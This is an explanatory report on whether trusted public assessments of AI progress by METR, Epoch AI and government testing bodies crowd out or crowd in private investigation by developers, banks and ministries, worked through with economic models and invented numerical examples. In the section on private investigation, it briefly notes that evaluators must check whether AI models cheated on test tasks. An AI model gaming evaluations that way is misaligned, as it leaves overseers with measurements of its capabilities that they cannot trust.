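# Do trusted public assessments of AI progress crowd out private investigation?

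## Who measures AI progress, and what others can find out for themselves

A few organisations regularly publish estimates of how capable artificial intelligence has become and how fast it is improving. The best known are METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. In this report, a *monitor* is an organisation that publishes such estimates, and a *public assessment* is an estimate it publishes. Everyone can see a public assessment and knows that everyone else can see it too.

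*Private investigation* is work that a developer, a ministry or a bank pays for to find out for itself how fast AI is advancing. Some economic models of costly information predict that people do less of it when a free public assessment becomes more accurate, which is called *crowding out*. Under other conditions, the models predict that people do more of it, which is called *crowding in*. How much either effect matters for AI depends on how heavily people rely on the trusted bodies that monitor it, and on what they could learn without them.

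### METR and the time horizon

METR's most famous product is a chart of *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A four-hour horizon is therefore a measure of how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

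METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (For some tasks it has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate.) It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises. One way to write such a curve is

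P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on this curve equals *h* × 4^(−1/k). For an imaginary model with *h* of four hours and *k* of 1, that is one hour, so the choice of success rate makes a large difference to the headline number.

In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein gave examples of the tasks. A person needs a few seconds to tell from a list of file names which file is likely to contain a password. An experienced data scientist needs a few minutes to write a short script that processes a small data file. A machine learning engineer needs about eight hours to repair a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled, which was among the hardest tasks in the suite in September 2025. A horizon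 is an average over tasks like these, and results on individual tasks vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a project led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West. The paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR posted its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to The Information's account of the update, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can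 finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The update also added work that needs judgment, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

METR's second line of work relies on access inside the companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was progressing at around twice its earlier rate.

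### The other monitors

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one scale. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index for internal models. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses that version. Epoch AI has also run its own test of whether progress has accelerated. It found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

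Governments also run their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models and publishes some of its results. The US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Some of these bodies have ties to the nonprofits. As of December 2026, METR lists the AI Security Institute as a partner and says that it gives technical assistance to the AI Office.

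A panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. The panel mostly gathers and weighs other people's research, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as one of its key references. Epoch AI also publishes time horizons on its website, and its *METR Time Horizons* cites METR's own analysis as the source of the numbers. So if an official finds that METR, Epoch AI and the international report agree, all three may be relying on the same METR measurement.

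### How much rests on one chart

METR had about 30 employees in April 2026. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile from that month reprinted in The Star, describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's time-horizon chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up, and AI companies competing for higher scores. The profile describes the idea that the chart is holding up the global stock market as a slight exaggeration. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the Times that the evaluations had been "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley.

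A public forecast from the venture capital firm Sequoia is firmer evidence than a journalist's impression of Wall Street. In January 2026, Sequoia's Pat Grady and Sonya Huang wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They extended METR's seven-month doubling trend to predict agents that reliably do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a full year of it by 2034.

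The press relies on METR more directly. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a February news story, opened by saying that the whole tech world seemed to be closely following the latest update to one graph. METR released its Anthropic assessment on November 5, and AP (2026) led a story with the finding the same day. Few newsrooms could have checked it, since the evidence came from inside the company.

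*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment also led many people who follow AI for a living to expect faster progress ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). One forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz's own view barely changed. He argued that the companies' statements and the published trends had already pointed the same way, and that anyone the assessment surprised had been making a mistake beforehand. If he is right, people could have worked out much of METR's finding by putting the public evidence together, but many had not done so.

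The evidence is weaker for officials. Partnerships and technical assistance show that governments want METR's expertise, and at least one government unit uses its software to run evaluations. None of this establishes that a minister has based a decision on the chart.

### What private investigation involves

A developer can test its own models before anyone outside has seen them. This is the most direct kind of private investigation, but even a routine evaluation takes a lot of work. One METR time-horizon evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks and partly because people must check whether the model cheated. The tasks also become too easy as models improve. By early 2026, models were close to solving everything in METR's enlarged suite, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, and by May METR was warning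 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anyone who builds a private test suite has the same problem and must keep paying human experts for longer tasks.

Companies can also survey their staff about how much AI speeds them up, which is cheap but unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the sample size, coarse questions and framing. Trials are better than surveys but have become harder to run. Some developers now decline to take part, or withhold tasks on which they expect AI to help, which biases the result.

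Outside analysts can also follow computing power through company accounts, chip sales and satellite pictures of data centres. This gives them a fair idea of how large the next training run could be, but a much worse idea of how good the model will be. States have intelligence services, though their findings seldom reach anyone else. Anyone can make an independent forecast or reanalyse a monitor's data.

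Re-analysis is the easiest option, because METR publishes its code and data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible statistical model and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time was stable but the individual horizons were less so. Both are useful checks on METR's arithmetic and assumptions, but neither uses new tasks, so a flaw in the tasks could affect all three analyses.

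*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index and METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap suggests that a company can learn things from its own records that no public chart contains. It does not show that METR mismeasured anything, because the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and real research is messier than METR's test tasks.

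Access is often a bigger obstacle than money. For the Anthropic assessment, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Any large bank could afford that much labour, roughly half a year of one person's work, but it could not buy the access.

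### Signals, precision and acting in step

Suppose ten friends have agreed to meet in a park when the rain stops. They have all heard a radio forecast that it will stop at two o'clock, and they all know that the others heard it too. Each friend also looks at the sky from a different window and makes a guess. The forecast is a *public signal* and each guess is a *private signal*. Both are evidence about when the rain will stop, and both can be wrong. The mistakes in the friends' guesses differ and tend to cancel out across the group, but a mistake in the forecast affects all ten friends at once and is called a *common error*.

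*Precision* measures how accurate a signal is and equals one divided by the variance of the signal's error, so halving the typical error quadruples the precision. Suppose the forecast and the guesses are equally precise and the friends have nothing else to go on. One of them, Anna, looks out and guesses three o'clock. If Anna cared only about staying dry, she would give the two signals equal weight and arrive at 2:30.

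But she also wants company. Say that her best arrival time lies halfway between her estimate of when the rain will stop and her estimate of when the others will arrive on average. That "halfway" is a *coordination weight* of one half, written α = ½. Now the forecast does two jobs for her, since it is evidence about the rain and also about what nine other people have just heard. Her view from the window helps only with the rain. If the others split the difference between forecast and window, Anna expects their average arrival to be 2:15 (halfway between the forecast's 2:00 and her own best estimate of 2:30), so she should aim for about 2:22. The others can reason in the same way and lean further towards the forecast too, which pulls her earlier again. The process settles at 2:20. In the formula behind this, the private signal gets a weight of

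(1 − α)τx / ((1 − α)τx + τy)

where τx is the precision of the private signal and τy that of the public one. With equal precisions and α = ½, the weight is one third. The window is as accurate as the radio, and Anna gives it half as much say.

The coordination weight can also be negative. Ten strangers who each want the park to themselves would give the forecast less weight, because they can infer from it when the others will come. With α = −1, the private signal gets a weight of two thirds, and Anna arrives at 2:40.

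Both situations are easy to find in AI. An investor who will have to sell shares to other investors cares what they believe about AI progress, and they have all seen METR's chart. A fund that profits only when it knows something the market has missed has reason to look elsewhere. These are inferences from models that economists built for central banks and financial markets, and applying those models to METR or Epoch AI requires separate evidence. Sequoia did use METR's trend, but that doesn't show whether the firm would have tested more AI models itself without the chart.

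## How a better public assessment reduces private investigation

In the park example, Anna could not improve either her radio forecast or her view from the window. Suppose she could pay for a better view. How much she should spend depends on how good the forecast is and on how much the other nine spend. Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, worked out the answer for a large group of people in her position and applied it to a monetary economy in which firms know different things about productivity. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, rewrote their model in simpler notation, which the formulas below use, and added a first step in which a public body chooses how good the forecast will be.

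### The three steps

The model has a true state θ, which here stands for how fast AI is advancing. Everyone starts with the same belief about θ, with mean θ̄ and precision τθ. A monitor then sets τy, the precision of its public assessment. Each actor learns τy and chooses the precision τx of its own investigation, at a cost C(τx). Finally, each actor sees the public assessment and its own finding, and acts on both.

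The monitor moves first for a practical reason. *The Welfare Implications of Costly Information Provision* (Colombo and Femminis, 2011) points out that statistics offices have to follow standard procedures, while private actors can go straight for the information they need. But an actor can decide what to spend before it sees the assessment, as long as it knows how good the assessment will be. A developer that tests its own model months before METR does could still test less because it expects METR to test the model.

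Each actor's payoff is

−a² + 2αaA + 2βθa + (terms the actor cannot affect)

where *a* is the actor's own action, *A* is the average action, α is the coordination weight and β is the weight the actor gives to the true state. Completing the square turns this into −(a − (αA + βθ))², plus terms the actor cannot affect. So each actor has a target, αA + βθ, and its loss is the square of the distance by which it misses. Anna's target was halfway between the end of the rain and the others' average arrival, which is the case α = β = ½. For a pension fund, *a* might be the share of its money in chip makers.

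If everyone has bought the same τx, the model has one symmetric equilibrium. Each actor begins with the action that suits the shared prior belief. It then moves by *b*x for every unit by which its private finding exceeds θ̄, and by *b*y for every unit by which the public assessment does:

*b*x = βτx / D

*b*y = βτy / ((1 − α)D)

D = (1 − α)τx + τy + τθ

D is the total precision of an actor's information, with private precision multiplied by 1 − α. With α = β = ½, equally precise signals and no prior information, *b*x is one third and *b*y is two thirds, which are Anna's weights.

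### What one more unit of private precision is worth

A private finding contains an error with variance 1/τx. The actor multiplies the finding by *b*x, so the error adds *b*x²/τx to its expected loss. Buying a little more precision shrinks that term at a rate of *b*x²/τx² per unit. (The actor would also adjust its weights slightly, but they were already the best available, so a tiny adjustment makes no difference to the result.) Substituting the formula for *b*x gives β²/D². An actor keeps buying until this benefit equals C′(τx), the cost of one more unit:

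β² / ((1 − α)τx + τy + τθ)² = C′(τx)

A higher τy makes the left side smaller, so τx must fall to make the two sides equal again. An actor with a good free assessment relies less on its own finding. Errors in that finding then do less harm, so reducing them is worth less.

When α is positive, actors have another reason to investigate less. The others also rely more on the assessment, so anyone who has read it can predict them better, and private knowledge of the truth becomes less useful for guessing what they will do. In *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* (2007, published as an article of the same title in 2008), Colombo and Femminis had already found that crowding out grows with the wish to match others. They studied what economists call a "beauty contest", a game in which players try to match both the truth and one another.

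If every unit of private precision costs the same amount *c*, the condition has a simple solution:

τx = (β/√c − τy − τθ) / (1 − α)

Each extra unit of public precision reduces private precision by 1/(1 − α) units until τy + τθ reaches β/√c. From that point on, actors acquire no private information.

The formula predates the debate about central banks. Ui traces it to models of competing producers by Li, McKelvey and Page (1987) and Vives (1988). In those models, α is negative because a firm wants to produce less when its rivals produce more.

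### A worked example

If β = 1, *c* = 0.01, τθ = 1 and α = 0.5, then β/√c = 10. These values are invented and the units are arbitrary. With no public assessment, each actor acquires (10 − 0 − 1)/0.5 = 18 units of private precision. If a monitor publishes an assessment with a precision of 4, each actor acquires 10 units. If the assessment has a precision of 9, each actor acquires none.

The precisions of independent signals add, so an actor's total precision is τθ + τy + τx. As the assessment improves, this total falls from 19 to 15 to 10. At τy = 9 the actors know less about AI progress than they did with no monitor, and their typical error is about 38% larger. Beyond that point the actors do no private investigation, so any improvement in the assessment raises the total. But the total returns to 19 only at τy = 18, when the assessment is as precise as each actor's own investigation was without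 a monitor.

The result depends heavily on α. The table gives private precision first and total precision second.

| Public precision τy | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 / 19 | 9 / 10 | 6 / 7 |
| 4 | 10 / 15 | 5 / 10 | 3.3 / 8.3 |
| 9 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| 18 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 19 | 0 / 19 |

Private investigation falls in every column, but the total falls only when actors want to match each other. If they don't care what others do, the total stays at 10 until private investigation stops. If they want to differ, the total rises throughout.

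To see why, rearrange the condition for a constant unit cost. Each actor buys private precision until its total precision equals

(β + α*b*x) / √c

The bracket measures how far an actor's target moves when the truth moves by one unit and the public assessment stays fixed. The target moves by β directly, and by a further α*b*x because the other actors respond to the truth through their private findings and this actor cares what they do.

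When α is zero, the bracket is always 1, so each actor wants a total of 10, whatever its source. When α is 0.5 and there is no assessment, *b*x is 1.8 and the bracket is 1.9. A good assessment leads the other actors to rely less on their private findings. This makes *b*x smaller, so the truth matters less to each actor. When α is −0.5, the others' private findings push the target in the opposite direction, and the bracket starts at 0.7 and grows to 1 as they stop investigating.

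Sensible actors may let themselves become less informed because they are trying to hit their targets, not to learn about AI for its own sake. With α = 0.5, the expected squared miss falls from 0.19 to 0.15 to 0.10 as τy rises from 0 to 4 to 9, because the other actors become easier to predict. Each actor also saves what it used to spend on investigation, so less knowledge need not mean lower welfare.

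Part of the fall comes from actors reacting to each other's cuts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the assessment's precision rises from 0 to 4 while everyone else keeps buying 18 units. One actor's best reply is to cut its purchase to about 11.4. If everyone does the same, the best reply falls to 10.3, then 10.1, and eventually settles at 10. Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009) explain the mechanism in a line that Colombo and Femminis quote, saying that people who want to do what others do "want to know what others know". By the same logic, when others stop learning something, they have less reason to learn it themselves.

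In the top row of the table, the actors keenest to match each other investigate most because β is held at 1. If the truth moves by one unit and everybody knows it, everybody's action moves by β/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is 0.5 but only 1 when α is zero. Actors with a higher α therefore have more at stake. *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, Szkup's (2012) slides on the paper of the same name, reports that private precision falls as α rises when this overall response is held fixed. Fixing the response at 2 in the example gives starting purchases of 18 for α = 0.5, 19 for α = 0 and 19.3 for α = −0.5. Each unit of public precision still removes two units, one unit and two thirds of a unit respectively.

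### When each extra unit costs more than the last

A constant unit cost is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the marginal cost of private precision rises with the amount bought, with C′(τx) = τx/1800. With α = 0.5 and no assessment, the actors again buy 18 units, where the marginal cost is 0.01. But they cut back much less as τy rises. They buy about 13.3 units when τy is 4 and about 8.7 when τy is 9, whereas actors with a constant unit cost buy none at that point. Total precision falls from 19 with no assessment to 18.3 when τy is 4, then rises to 18.7 when τy is 9 and returns to 19 when τy is 10.

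Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, proved that this holds generally. ("Convex" means that marginal cost rises.) If actors with a constant unit cost and actors with a rising one buy the same amount of private precision, a better public assessment makes those with the constant cost cut more. When the benefit of private precision falls below a constant cost, an actor cuts until the benefit rises back to that cost. With a rising cost, each cut also lowers the cost of the last remaining unit, so benefit and cost meet after a smaller cut. At the starting point of the example, one unit of public precision displaces two units of private precision under the constant cost and about 1.3 under the rising one.

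Actors stop investigating completely only if the first unit of investigation costs more than it is worth. Szkup says that Colombo, Femminis and Pavan assumed that marginal cost starts at zero, so everyone always finds a little investigation worthwhile.

It isn't clear whether a constant or a rising cost of precision is more realistic for AI. Colombo and Femminis defend the constant cost with Myatt and Wallace's example of market research. If each interview costs the same and precision is proportional to the number of interviews, each unit of precision costs the same. Timing human experts on test tasks is similar, as long as the next ten tasks cost about as much as the last ten. But the tasks have to keep getting longer, and some of the most useful evidence isn't for sale. An outsider who has already used the cheap public evidence may therefore face steeply rising costs, which would make crowding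 out milder than in the first example.

A bank that wants to test AI models itself has to hire people and build a test suite before it learns anything, and neither cost curve above includes these set-up costs. The model in Wong (2008), *Information acquisition, dissemination, and transparency of monetary policy*, is closer to this case. Firms can pay a fixed amount to learn the state of the economy exactly, and the amount is lower for some firms than for others. As the central bank's announcement becomes more precise, firms stop paying one by one, whereas in the model above they would all trim their budgets.

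Wong also found a feedback effect that the three-step model leaves out. The central bank learns about the economy by watching what firms do, but once firms rely on its announcements, their behaviour gives it less information. The effect should be weaker for METR, which gets much of its evidence from its own tests. It would matter more for an assessment such as the International AI Safety Report, which mostly reviews other people's research.

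### When actors choose what to learn

In the model so far, actors choose how much precision to buy but not what kind of evidence to look for. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) removes that restriction. Actors can design any private signal, including one about what others have learned, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Halving the remaining variance therefore costs the same whether the actor starts out ignorant or well informed.

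Ui measured total information as how much the public and private signals together reduce uncertainty about θ. In the ordinary case with a single equilibrium, and as long as actors still investigate, better public information reduces the total if α is positive, raises it if α is negative, and leaves it unchanged if α is zero.

An actor keeps learning until its uncertainty about its target falls to a fixed level, which depends only on the cost of information. When α is zero, the target depends only on the truth, so a better public assessment starts the actor closer to where it would have stopped anyway. When α is positive, the target also depends on what other actors do. As those others rely more on the assessment, the actor can reach the same certainty about its target while knowing less about the truth.

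Ui also calculated how much private information one extra unit of public information displaces:

(1 − αγ) / (1 − α(2 − γ))

Some variance remains after the public assessment, and γ is the share of it that an actor's own learning removes. If γ is 0.8, one unit of public information displaces 1.5 units of private information when α = 0.5, exactly one unit when α = 0, and 0.875 units when α = −0.5.

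The same rule about total information holds in the three-step model with a constant unit cost, and Ui showed that it also holds for at least one other cost function for flexible learning. It fails in the example with rising marginal cost, where total precision began to rise once τy passed about 5, even though α was 0.5. When coordination is strong (α above ½), flexible learning can also produce several equilibria, and in one of them a better public assessment leads actors to investigate more.

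Myatt and Wallace modeled actors who divide their attention among many sources. They too found, according to Colombo and Femminis, that people acquire less precise private signals when they care more about matching each other. In Myatt and Wallace's model, the more carefully people study the same source, the more similar their errors become, until the source works much like a public announcement. The separate re-analyses of METR's data may be an example, since any flaw in METR's tasks would affect them all.

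### Where the model fits AI badly

The model assumes infinitely many identical actors, each too small to affect the average. In reality, only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and when one speeds up, the average moves and its rivals notice. Actors' costs also differ enormously, because developers have access that a bank cannot buy.

If investigation costs differ, a better assessment stops the actors with higher costs first. Take two actors with α = 0, β = 1 and τθ = 1, whose costs per unit of precision are 0.01 and 0.04. They stop investigating when the assessment's precision, τy, reaches 9 and 4 respectively. At τy = 4, the second actor stops, while the first still acquires 5 units of precision privately. If banks and ministries resemble the second actor and developers resemble the first, banks and ministries would stop long before developers did.

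Actors in the model also never share their private findings, but a developer can publish its own evaluations. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) analyses a beauty contest in which actors have different positions in a network and one of them may share what it knows. Even when sharing is free, that actor may keep its signal private to stop its neighbours from reacting too strongly to it. A large developer could have the same reason to withhold its evaluations, in addition to the usual commercial ones.

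The model assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which implies that the value of further investigation depends on the assessment's precision but not on its findings. In practice, a surprising result can make people investigate more, which the model does not capture. For example, METR's finding of a speedup at Anthropic gave a sceptical reader more reason to check than a finding of no change would have.

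Actors in the model also know τy exactly, whereas users of METR's chart don't. They could conclude from METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours that precision had dropped, but not by how much. People decide how much to spend based on how precise they think the assessment is. In the example with α = 0, suppose actors believe τy is 4 when it is 1. They buy 5 units of precision instead of 8, and end up with a total precision of 7 while believing they have 10.

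The model also assumes that everyone wants to know the same θ. A bank may care more about whether AI can process its loan applications than about how long a programming task AI can finish. METR's chart is weak evidence about loan processing, so it should displace little of the bank's own work on that question. Crowding out should be strongest where the private work would have measured the same thing as the monitor.

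Finally, each actor in the model buys information once and acts once, but AI keeps changing. Public and private findings both go out of date quickly, so anyone who wants private knowledge has to keep paying for it. Much of that money goes into things that last, such as trained staff, test suites and working relationships with developers. In the model, an actor that bought nothing at τy = 9 would buy 18 units as soon as the assessment disappeared, but a ministry that had closed its testing team would need much longer to resume its own investigations.

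## When a public assessment leads others to investigate more

A public assessment can make private investigation more valuable when a decision is all-or-nothing, as many decisions about AI are. A government either imposes emergency limits on AI training or it doesn't, so knowing more helps only if it could change that decision. A pension fund, by contrast, can put slightly more or less of its money into chip makers, so any gain in knowledge improves its choice a little.

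### A yes-or-no decision

Suppose a government wants to impose limits only if AI progress has really accelerated. Needless limits would cost 100, and so would failing to impose them when the acceleration is real, so the government acts if it thinks acceleration is more than 50% likely. For 10, it can also buy a check by its own experts, who reach the right answer 80% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

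If the government puts the probability of acceleration at 50%, it expects to lose 50 whether or not it acts. Following its experts, who are wrong 20% of the time, reduces the expected loss to 20, so the check is worth 30. If the government starts at 10%, the check is worth nothing, because even a finding of acceleration would raise the probability only to about 31%, and the government still wouldn't act. The check is also worth nothing at 90%, because a finding of no acceleration would lower the probability only to about 69%, and the government would still act.

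Now a monitor publishes a free assessment. If the acceleration is real, the assessment has a 54% chance of being alarming, 40% of being ambiguous and 6% of being reassuring. If it isn't real, those chances are 6%, 40% and 54%. The table gives the government's new probability of acceleration, followed by the value of a check.

| Result of the assessment | Government that started at 50% | Government that started at 10% |
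|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 50% / 30 | 10% / 0 |
| Reassuring | 10% / 0 | 1% / 0 |
| Ambiguous | 50% / 30 | 10% / 0 |
| Alarming | 90% / 0 | 50% / 30 |

Without an assessment, the undecided government always buys the check. With one, it buys the check only after an ambiguous result, which happens 40% of the time, so the assessment crowds out investigation. The same assessment crowds in investigation by the sceptical government, which never buys the check without an assessment but does after an alarming result. That government has about an 11% chance of seeing such a result.

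The value of investigating also depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes would do. If missing a real acceleration would mean a loss of 900, the government should impose limits whenever the probability of one is above 10%. A reassuring result that lowered the probability from 50% to 10% would put the government exactly at that threshold, and a check by its own experts would be worth 54. After an ambiguous result, the check would be worth nothing because the government would impose limits whatever its experts found. So a government that mainly fears missing an acceleration may have most reason to investigate after a reassuring result.

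The general rule in *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) is that whether two sources of information replace or reinforce each other depends on where an actor's beliefs stand relative to a decision boundary, the beliefs at which the actor would switch from one choice to another. Exactly at a boundary, even an imprecise check can be worth doing. According to *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (2025), the value of a weak check there is proportional to the square root of its precision, so a check with a quarter of the precision is worth half as much.

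### When success depends on others joining

Limits on AI training might also fail because too few countries adopt them. *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015) studies decisions that pay off only if enough others make the same choice, using investors in an emerging economy as its example. Each investor can pay a cost T to invest, and receives 1 if the share who invest is at least 1 − θ and nothing otherwise. Here θ is the strength of the economy, so a stronger economy needs fewer investors. Nobody sees θ directly, but each investor can buy a more precise private signal about it before deciding.

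An investor can err by investing in a project that fails or by passing on one that succeeds. Extra precision is valuable only because it reduces the average loss from these mistakes, and it is most valuable when the two are about equally likely.

In this model, the public information forms the investors' shared starting belief. They know both its mean and its precision when they decide how much to investigate, whereas in the three-step model they know only its precision. Szkup and Trevino concentrate on T = ½, where the two mistakes are equally bad. Their online appendix shows that investors then acquire more precise private information as the mean of the shared belief moves from either side towards ½, where success and failure are equally likely. This matches the government example, because news that makes the outcome less certain makes a check more valuable.

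Their less obvious result is that a more precise public belief leads investors to buy more private precision if the belief's mean lies within some interval around ½, and less if it lies outside. When a precise belief is centred near the tipping point, the truth probably lies close to that point, so a small error in an investor's signal can lead to the wrong decision. When the belief is centred far from the tipping point, more precision makes a wrong decision less likely even without private information.

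When the mean is exactly ½, the value of one more unit of private precision simplifies to

√τy / (4π√τx (τx + τy))

where τy is now the precision of the shared public belief. This rises with τy only while τx is greater than τy, so the reversal needs investors whose private information is already better than the public information. Suppose everyone's private precision is 10 and public precision rises from 1 to 4. With a mean of ½, the value of another unit of private precision rises by 57%. With a mean of 0, where the expected state requires every investor to join, it falls by about three quarters.

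Many users of AI assessments don't meet that condition. A developer may know more about its own models than any monitor does, but a bank usually doesn't. The same formula implies that a whole investigation, started from nothing, is worth less when a belief centred on the tipping point becomes more precise. The truth is then probably so close to the tipping point that the investigation is less likely to show which side it is on. An extra unit of precision becomes more valuable only to someone who already has a lot of it.

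The reversal comes from the yes-or-no choice, not from the need to act together, so it could also apply to one government acting alone. When T is ½, other investors' reactions never add to the incentive to investigate, and they reduce it when the mean isn't ½. The reversal can also occur when one mistake is worse than the other. Szkup and Trevino prove that crowding in occurs for some beliefs over a range of T around ½, and their simulations suggest that it does for every T between 0 and 1.

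### Separate questions and higher stakes

A monitor can settle one question and leave a related one open. Suppose the government wants to act only if AI progress has doubled in speed *and* AI itself has caused most of the increase. It thinks the first is 40% likely, the second is 50% likely, and the two are independent, so it puts the chance of both at 20%. A wrong decision in either direction again means a loss of 100.

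Without a monitor, a study that established the cause would be worth nothing. Even if it found that AI was the main cause, the chance that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause would be only 40%, and the government would do nothing. A monitor then establishes whether progress has doubled. If it has, the chance of both rises to 50%, and the study is worth 50. If it hasn't, the study is still worth nothing. Before the monitor publishes, the study's expected value is therefore 20 (a 40% chance of 50) rather than zero.

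Applying this to AI is an inference, but published models contain similar effects. In *Information Diversity and Complementarities in Trading and Information Acquisition*, Goldstein and Yang (2015) modelled an asset whose value depends on two factors, with different traders informed about each. Aggressive trading on one factor makes trading on the other less uncertain, which encourages traders to research it. In *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps*, Liang and Mu (2018) modelled information sources that share an unknown distortion. Once people learn about the distortion from one source, they can interpret the others better. For example, if a monitor worked out how much leaked test questions inflate AI scores, developers could learn more from their own tests with the same flaw.

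An assessment can also make knowing the true state more important to others. In *Voluntary Precision Disclosure and Endogenous Market Feedback*, a precise disclosure by a firm's manager signals confidence and higher future investment, which makes information about the firm more valuable to traders. This can outweigh the usual crowding out. The same can happen in the three-step model if β, the weight of the true state in an actor's payoff, rises when the assessment appears. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, an assessment with a precision of 4 cut private precision from 18 units to 10. If the assessment also raised β from 1 to 1.5, private precision would instead rise from 18 to 20. If it raised β to 1.4, private precision would stay at 18.

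### Reversals in financial markets

*The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* (Aoyagi, 2025) models a trader big enough to move the price of an asset. Dealers set the price after seeing the total of the trader's order and random orders from someone who knows nothing. The better informed the dealers think the trader is, the more they move the price in response to orders, and the less the trader earns from each piece of knowledge.

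Free public information has two opposite effects here. It narrows the trader's lead over the dealers, which discourages research. It also lets the dealers learn from something besides orders, so orders move the price less and the trader can trade more aggressively on private knowledge. Aoyagi found that the second effect can outweigh the first when public information is poor, but the first is stronger once public information is good enough. In that case, demand for private information rises and then falls as public information improves.

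In this report's notation, Aoyagi's formulas imply that better public information encourages research as long as

τx > 2(τθ + τy)

so the trader's own signal has to be more than twice as precise as the prior belief and the public signal combined. Take an invented example in which the prior precision is 1 and private precision has a constant unit cost. A trader who buys 8 units when there is no public signal buys about 9.5 when its precision is 4, 8.8 when it is 9, and 6.6 when it is 18. If the trader would have bought less than twice the prior precision with no public signal, demand only falls.

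The result requires that the trader affects the price and can choose how precise its signal is. If the trader could only be fully informed or uninformed, better public information would always discourage research by lowering the profit from being informed. Greater uncertainty about the asset and more random trading each widen the range over which better public information encourages research.

A hedge fund with large positions in AI companies might fit this model. A ministry doesn't, because no dealer watches its orders and moves a price against it. But part of the algebra also applies outside markets. The trader's profit is proportional to the standard deviation of the change that private research makes to the trader's estimate. The value of research takes the same form for an actor exactly at its tipping point, if the loss from a wrong decision grows in proportion to how far the truth is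 from that point. Such an actor would follow the same rule as the trader if a better public assessment left it undecided.

Cai and Dong (2023), in *Public disclosure and private information acquisition*, found another way that public disclosure can lead investors to do more research. In their model, investors hold shares briefly and then have to resell them. If more investors do research, today's price reflects more of what they know, which makes research less profitable. But the resale price will also reflect more of it, which makes research more profitable. The second effect can produce several equilibria, because investors may all do research if they expect others to, and may all do none if they don't.

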